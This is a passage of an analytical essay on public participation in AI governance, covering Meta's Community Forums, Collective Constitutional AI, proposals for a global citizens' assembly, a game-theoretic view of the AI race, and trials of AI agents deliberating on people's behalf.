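A company's assembly could also delay regulation. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, a book chapter on Meta's Oversight Board, considers whether the Board protects executives from pressure they ought to feel. It cites Flew and Gillette's term "pre-emptive self-regulation" for a company's own arrangements that hold back public rules. An assembly might delay regulation more effectively than a panel of experts, because a politician who overruled it would appear to be overruling the people.

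Ovadya and colleagues designed the Democracy Levels partly to expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are. They prefer to compare a company with its past record and its competitors rather than with an ideal, since taking on too much at once can backfire. The levels work well against a company that exaggerates, but not against one that accurately describes its forum as advisory and still uses the goodwill to keep regulators away.

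Their own advice to companies makes the worry more serious. The Levels Decision Tool lists an opportunity for "decreased criticism or consequences" among the considerations in favour of sharing power, and notes that acting early can "accelerate preferential regulatory outcomes". The tool understandably appeals to executives' interests, since they need some reason to take part, but these are the benefits that critics expect companies to seek. A company could best answer these critics by carrying out a recommendation that it opposed and that cost it money.

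### A global assembly independent of labs and governments

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI labs and national governments. They had argued in a Fortune article with Andrew Sorota for choosing citizens at random to govern AI (Landemore, Sorota and Tang 2023). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, they apply that idea to the speed of AI development and call for the independent assembly (Landemore and Tang 2026).

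Landemore and Tang wrote after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026 and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. They argue that agreement among the executives cannot stop the race, because the labs' race with each other is part of a larger one between the United States and China. American labs and officials use competition with China as their main argument against binding regulation at home.

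Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go for the hare. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Some illustrative payoffs for one lab show how this differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma.

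| The lab's choice | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 2 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a lab that believes its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects a payoff of 4*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above one half. If there are five labs and all of them must slow down, each needs to be about 84% sure that each rival will do so, assuming that the rivals decide independently. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lab does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so trust makes no difference.

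If the race is a stag hunt, the players need assurance that the others will cooperate. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Verification has begun, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have. But the labs engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival lab has little reason to trust the verdict, and a rival government has even less. An assembly drawn from the whole world would have no stake in any one lab or country winning, but it would still rely on technical evaluators to find out what the labs were doing.

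Landemore and Tang rely on assurance, rather than coercion or a single world power, to maintain the agreement. In a true stag hunt that could be enough. A lab that breaks the agreement loses the shared slowdown as soon as the others find out, so it has a selfish reason to follow the verdict. But a lab or government that expects a lasting advantage from getting there first, and doubts that the danger is real, faces the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. It would take penalties, not witnesses, to change its mind, and penalties would require the governments that Landemore and Tang want to keep at a distance.

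Independence is also hard to achieve in authoritarian states. Ovadya's hope for Chinese participation depends on China controlling the broadcasts at home. His 2021 paper says that whether people can safely take part will vary by case. Organisers who refused to deal with Beijing would struggle to recruit Chinese members openly, and an assembly without them could hardly reassure either side.

Governments could decide together through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include Ovadya's foundation, wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to such bodies. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September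 it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The summary of its white paper, which the Social Science Research Council published, describes a link between local deliberation and global forums. Such a link could reach many more people than one assembly, but the Global Dialogue exists to build agreement among countries, so citizens would advise governments that remain free to disagree.

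Ovadya and colleagues respond to the charge that assemblies take too long by arguing that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers another partial answer, proposing that assemblies set limits on emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. That would help with emergencies that somebody foresaw. Landemore herself is less confident about a full global process. In her 2026 Noema essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she calls an in-person process across as many countries as possible the right move if there were a few years to spare, but warns that there may not be.

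### Where the disagreement lies

Some of these disputes are about principle, and no experiment will settle how much a majority may impose on a minority. Four others depend at least partly on evidence:

1. **Competence.** Can ordinary people make sound decisions about AI when they depend on experts for most of what they know about it?
2. **Binding power.** Will a company or government carry out a result that it dislikes?
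3. **Acceptance by outsiders.** Do people who had no seat accept the result, especially those whose side lost?
4. **Global reach at sufficient speed.** Can an assembly include people from rival and authoritarian states and still finish before the decision has to be made?

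## What the trials show on the disputed points

Companies have run most of the trials that bear on these four questions, and Meta has run more than any other. Meta calls its trials Community Forums and says it designs and runs them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Most of these forums are deliberative polls, in which participants rate proposals that the organisers have written. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, calls its own processes "alignment assemblies". They gather public input on how AI should behave or be governed.

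Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's trial at L1, the same advisory level as Meta's forums on AI. The other levels in the table are the author's own judgements.

| Convener and date | Participants | Countries | Question | Known effect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | What to do about misleading climate content | Led to larger forums; no policy change named | L1 |
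| Meta, December 2022 | over 6,000 | 32 countries | Meta's responsibility for bullying in virtual reality | "Mute assist" tool | L1 |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | about 1,000 | US | Principles an AI model should follow | One clause used to train a deployed model | L1 |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | Principles for chatbots | User notifications, approach to chatbot memory, neutral default for agents | L1 |
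| Taiwan's digital ministry, March 2024 | about 450 | Taiwan | Online information and scam advertising | A law on online fraud followed | L1 |
| Meta, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should personalise their help | None named | L1 |
| OpenAI, published August 2025 | over 1,000 | Worldwide | How OpenAI's models should behave | Some changes to the model spec | L1 at most |
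| Meta and five other companies, November 2025 | 503 | India, US | Uses of AI agents and safeguards | None named | L1 |
| Meta, November 2025 | 580 | India, US | Rules for AI glasses | Briefings for product teams | L1 |

### Competence

The forum on AI glasses shows in some detail how deliberation affects people's opinions. One report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab covers the forum's 319 American participants, and a second covers its 261 Indian participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). These participants are separate from the 503 people who discussed AI agents in another forum that month. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives a rounder total of 550 for the glasses forum.

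Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They talked in small video groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members to speak, and then questioned panels of experts with competing views. A control group took the surveys before and after the event but did not take part in it.

Among the Americans, opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for glasses that record only on the wearer's command rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Many participants worried about bystanders being recorded without their consent, though they thought automatic processing could help people with disabilities.

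In the American forum, most of the 18-point rise in opposition to always-on glasses came from people who had not taken a side. Support fell by only 2.2 points, while the share in the middle or without an answer fell by 15.8. The Indian forum also changed many existing opinions. Opposition there rose from 30.1% to 51.8%, and a 13.1-point fall in support accounts for more than half of that rise.

Participants learned new terms more easily than they learned how AI works. The share of Americans who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But only 13.4% could identify the kinds of data that language models use, up from 12.0%. In India the figure was 15.8%, slightly lower than before the event. People can judge whether glasses should record strangers in a café without knowing this, but the gap would be much more serious in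 an assembly that had to set the safety tests a model must pass before release.

In all nine countries in the 2023 and 2024 forums, and in both countries in the glasses forum, more participants also said after deliberating than before that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The increases ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Participants may have learned about real benefits, but they may also have felt grateful to their hosts or grown used to the technology. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%.

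A control group can rule out some other explanations, such as news coverage or the effect of answering the same questions twice. It cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the discussion, because participants got all three. The published results do not rule out news coverage as an explanation for changes in views of AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares how the two groups changed on policy proposals, but not on whether AI has a positive impact. The reports on AI glasses compare the groups only before the event.

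The comparison shows that the forum changed opinions on some of the 2023 proposals, more in some countries than in others. The change in participants' opinions differed significantly from the change in the control group's on 11 of the 38 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such differences per country.

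Americans' views of AI worsened between the 2023 and 2025 forums, even though deliberation improved them each time. The share who saw a positive impact after deliberation fell from 54.4% to 47.2%, a drop of 7.2 points, although the text of the Stanford report gives 9.7. The share before deliberation fell further, from 49.8% to 38.2%.

A short conversation with a chatbot can reproduce part of what deliberation does. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models for about ten minutes. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum. On average, the opinions of people who discussed the proposals tended to move in the same directions as in those polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. But the polls had also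 narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chats did not. If information alone can produce the average shift, the case for an expensive assembly depends more on the effects of bringing together people who disagree.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether ordinary people can supply principles good enough to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt et al., 2024) describes the steps.

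1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the population.
2. Participants used Polis to vote on one another's suggested rules and add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, so each person voted on fewer than 40 statements on average.
3. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. It scored each statement by multiplying its estimated level of support in one group by its level in the other. A rule with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64, while one with 100% in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.40.
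4. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with high scores, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training.
5. They trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers using these principles, and then rewarded it for answers that an AI judge preferred on the same basis.
6. They compared it with a model trained in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

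About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, including age, disability and religion. Public input therefore need not make a model worse. But participants had no briefing and did not talk to one another, so the trial provides little evidence about citizens' assemblies. The scoring also favoured rules that both groups already liked, although a fair procedure matters most for the rules on which they disagree.

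The Collective Intelligence Project also worked with OpenAI in 2023 to survey about 1,000 Americans on which AI risks concerned them most. A ranking of risks can help a company set priorities, but someone still has to decide what to do about each one.

### Binding power

A company at L1 promises nothing in advance, so the best evidence of a forum's power is what the company did afterwards. Meta says that its forum on virtual reality played "a direct role" in introducing mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits participants with influencing user notifications, the company's approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default for AI agents. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* names no product change.

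Most of these changes probably suited Meta anyway. Participants in 2023 agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations as long as users know about it, which helps a company that wants to sell personalised assistants. None of Meta's accounts describes the company dropping a plan because participants objected.

AI glasses would be a harder test. Meta's summary of that forum reports the strong support for user controls but omits the opposition to always-on recording. If Meta later sold always-on glasses with an off switch, it could cite the support for user controls, even though most participants in both countries opposed such glasses. So far Meta has said only that its product teams "receive briefings" on the findings.

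Survey ratings also leave a company a lot of discretion. After deliberation, 74.1% of Indian participants agreed that governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public, and 71.4% agreed that people should decide for themselves. At least 45% must have agreed with both. An assembly that had to write a single rule would have needed to decide which took priority, but after a poll the company can decide that itself.

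In April 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would publish more about how it acts on forum results, and that the Lab would hold calls with past participants to explain Meta's response. Meta has since published the accounts of the metaverse and 2023 forums described above. But its page on the 2024 forum, updated 17 months after the event, lists the findings but not what Meta did about them.

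Anthropic's trial had a small effect. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one of the public's clauses, which encourages respect for disability rights, to train a deployed model. They add that the trial could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its criteria in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt those principles.

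OpenAI's ten grants of $100,000 each gave the teams no power over its models. In 2025 the company went further and asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contested requests. Their judgements mostly agreed with OpenAI's model spec, according to *Collective alignment* (2025). Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, but it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work and refused to allow political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass persuasion.

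That refusal may well have been wise, and OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining it, which is what the weaker promise in Ovadya's platform assembly would require. But OpenAI's participants answered alone, without balanced briefings or a chance to hear other people's reasons. A survey like this collects first reactions, so a company has less reason to defer to the result.

Governments can turn a recommendation into law. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry consulted about 450 people on online information and scam advertising, and the legislature passed a law against online fraud that summer. Legislators were free to ignore the participants, and public anger about scams might have led to a law anyway. Still, no company trial in the table was followed by anything comparable.

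An assembly does not necessarily have power even if a public body convenes it. Snohomish County, in Washington State, convened 40 residents in 2026, and they made 35 recommendations. These are more concrete than approval ratings, but the residents' influence depends on how many the county carries out.

### Acceptance by outsiders

Almost all the evidence on acceptance comes from people who took part in the forums. In *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (WIRED, July 2023), Ovadya reports that 82% of participants in the metaverse forum would recommend the format to Meta for future decisions. In the glasses forum, 87% of American participants and 93.3% of Indian participants called the event valuable. Their approval is weak evidence of acceptance among people who didn't take part, because participants had spent hours being heard.

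The control groups were made up of people similar to the participants but without a seat, and the organisers were already surveying them twice. The Lab could easily have shown them the results and asked whether they would accept a rule based on those results, particularly if they disagreed with it. The reports on AI glasses include no answers to such a question.

Lack of publicity is another obstacle. In his article, Ovadya praises the metaverse forum as ambitious but notes that Meta "quietly announced" the results. People outside a forum can't accept conclusions they never hear about, and the broadcasts Ovadya relies on for legitimacy would do little good without an audience.

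Successful deliberation may even make public acceptance harder. Opposition to always-on glasses rose by 18 points among the American participants, while people who did not take part had no reason to change their views. This is close to Lafont's concern, because a decision based on the participants' final views would reflect opinions that the wider public did not yet hold. Ovadya could reply that outsiders would have changed their views in the same way if they had taken part.

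That reply works only if participants resemble everyone else. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels of volunteers. About a third expressed interest, and 1,545 took part. YouGov weighted the results by traits such as age and education, but weighting, like stratifying a lottery among volunteers, may not correct for other differences between people who volunteer and people who don't.

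### Global reach at sufficient speed

Meta's forums show that organisers can recruit people in many countries at once, but not that people from different countries can reach a decision together. In 2023 each country's participants deliberated separately in their own language, and Chang and colleagues describe the result as four independent deliberations. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes the 2024 forum as five independent deliberations. Americans and Indians also held separate discussions about AI glasses.

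None of Meta's forums on AI included China. Saudi Arabia and Turkey took part in 2024, which suggests that a forum can operate under a restrictive government when the subject is how an AI agent should personalise its help. Military AI or state surveillance would be much harder to raise.

Even in a democracy, a sample can be unrepresentative. The Stanford report describes its Indian participants as representative of the general population, but 61.8% were men and only 17.6% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. Half of the Indian participants also agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", compared with 20% of Americans. Some of that difference may arise because the Indian participants were more inclined to agree with survey statements, but the difference deserves investigation before anyone uses the same software for binding decisions.

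The discussions take only a weekend, but the Lab published its reports on the 2023 and 2024 forums about six months after each event, and its findings on AI glasses after about seven. Meta may have seen the results sooner. Still, a quarterly assembly on an AI constitution would need to work much faster, and an assembly on a release like Kimi K3.1 Pro would need to be even quicker.

AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf might close some of that gap. In a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three processes:

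- **Direct discussion.** The person debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Pluralistic agents.** An AI agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI.** One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget without a debate.

Participants gave the three processes average satisfaction scores of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the most favourable of three satisfaction measures. On the other two, by the author's calculation from the published effect sizes, the agents closed about 58% of the gap when people compared the processes directly, and 40% in ratings they gave during the discussions.

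Direct discussion also involved no other humans, so the study does not show that agents come close to a real assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

Agents also create a new kind of inequality. In 5,947 debates between agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence on the budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and also if they spoke later or asked for exact amounts. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. A lottery gives each member one seat, but a member with a better model or a more stubborn agent could have more than an equal say. Organisers could supply everyone with the same model and limit the length of messages, though it would be harder to stop people from telling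 their agents never to compromise.

The opposite problem appeared when Anthis and colleagues had agents draft policies in 1,000 other simulated debates. The agents agreed so readily that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. That is fast enough for a quarterly assembly, but people who truly disagreed would probably have taken longer.
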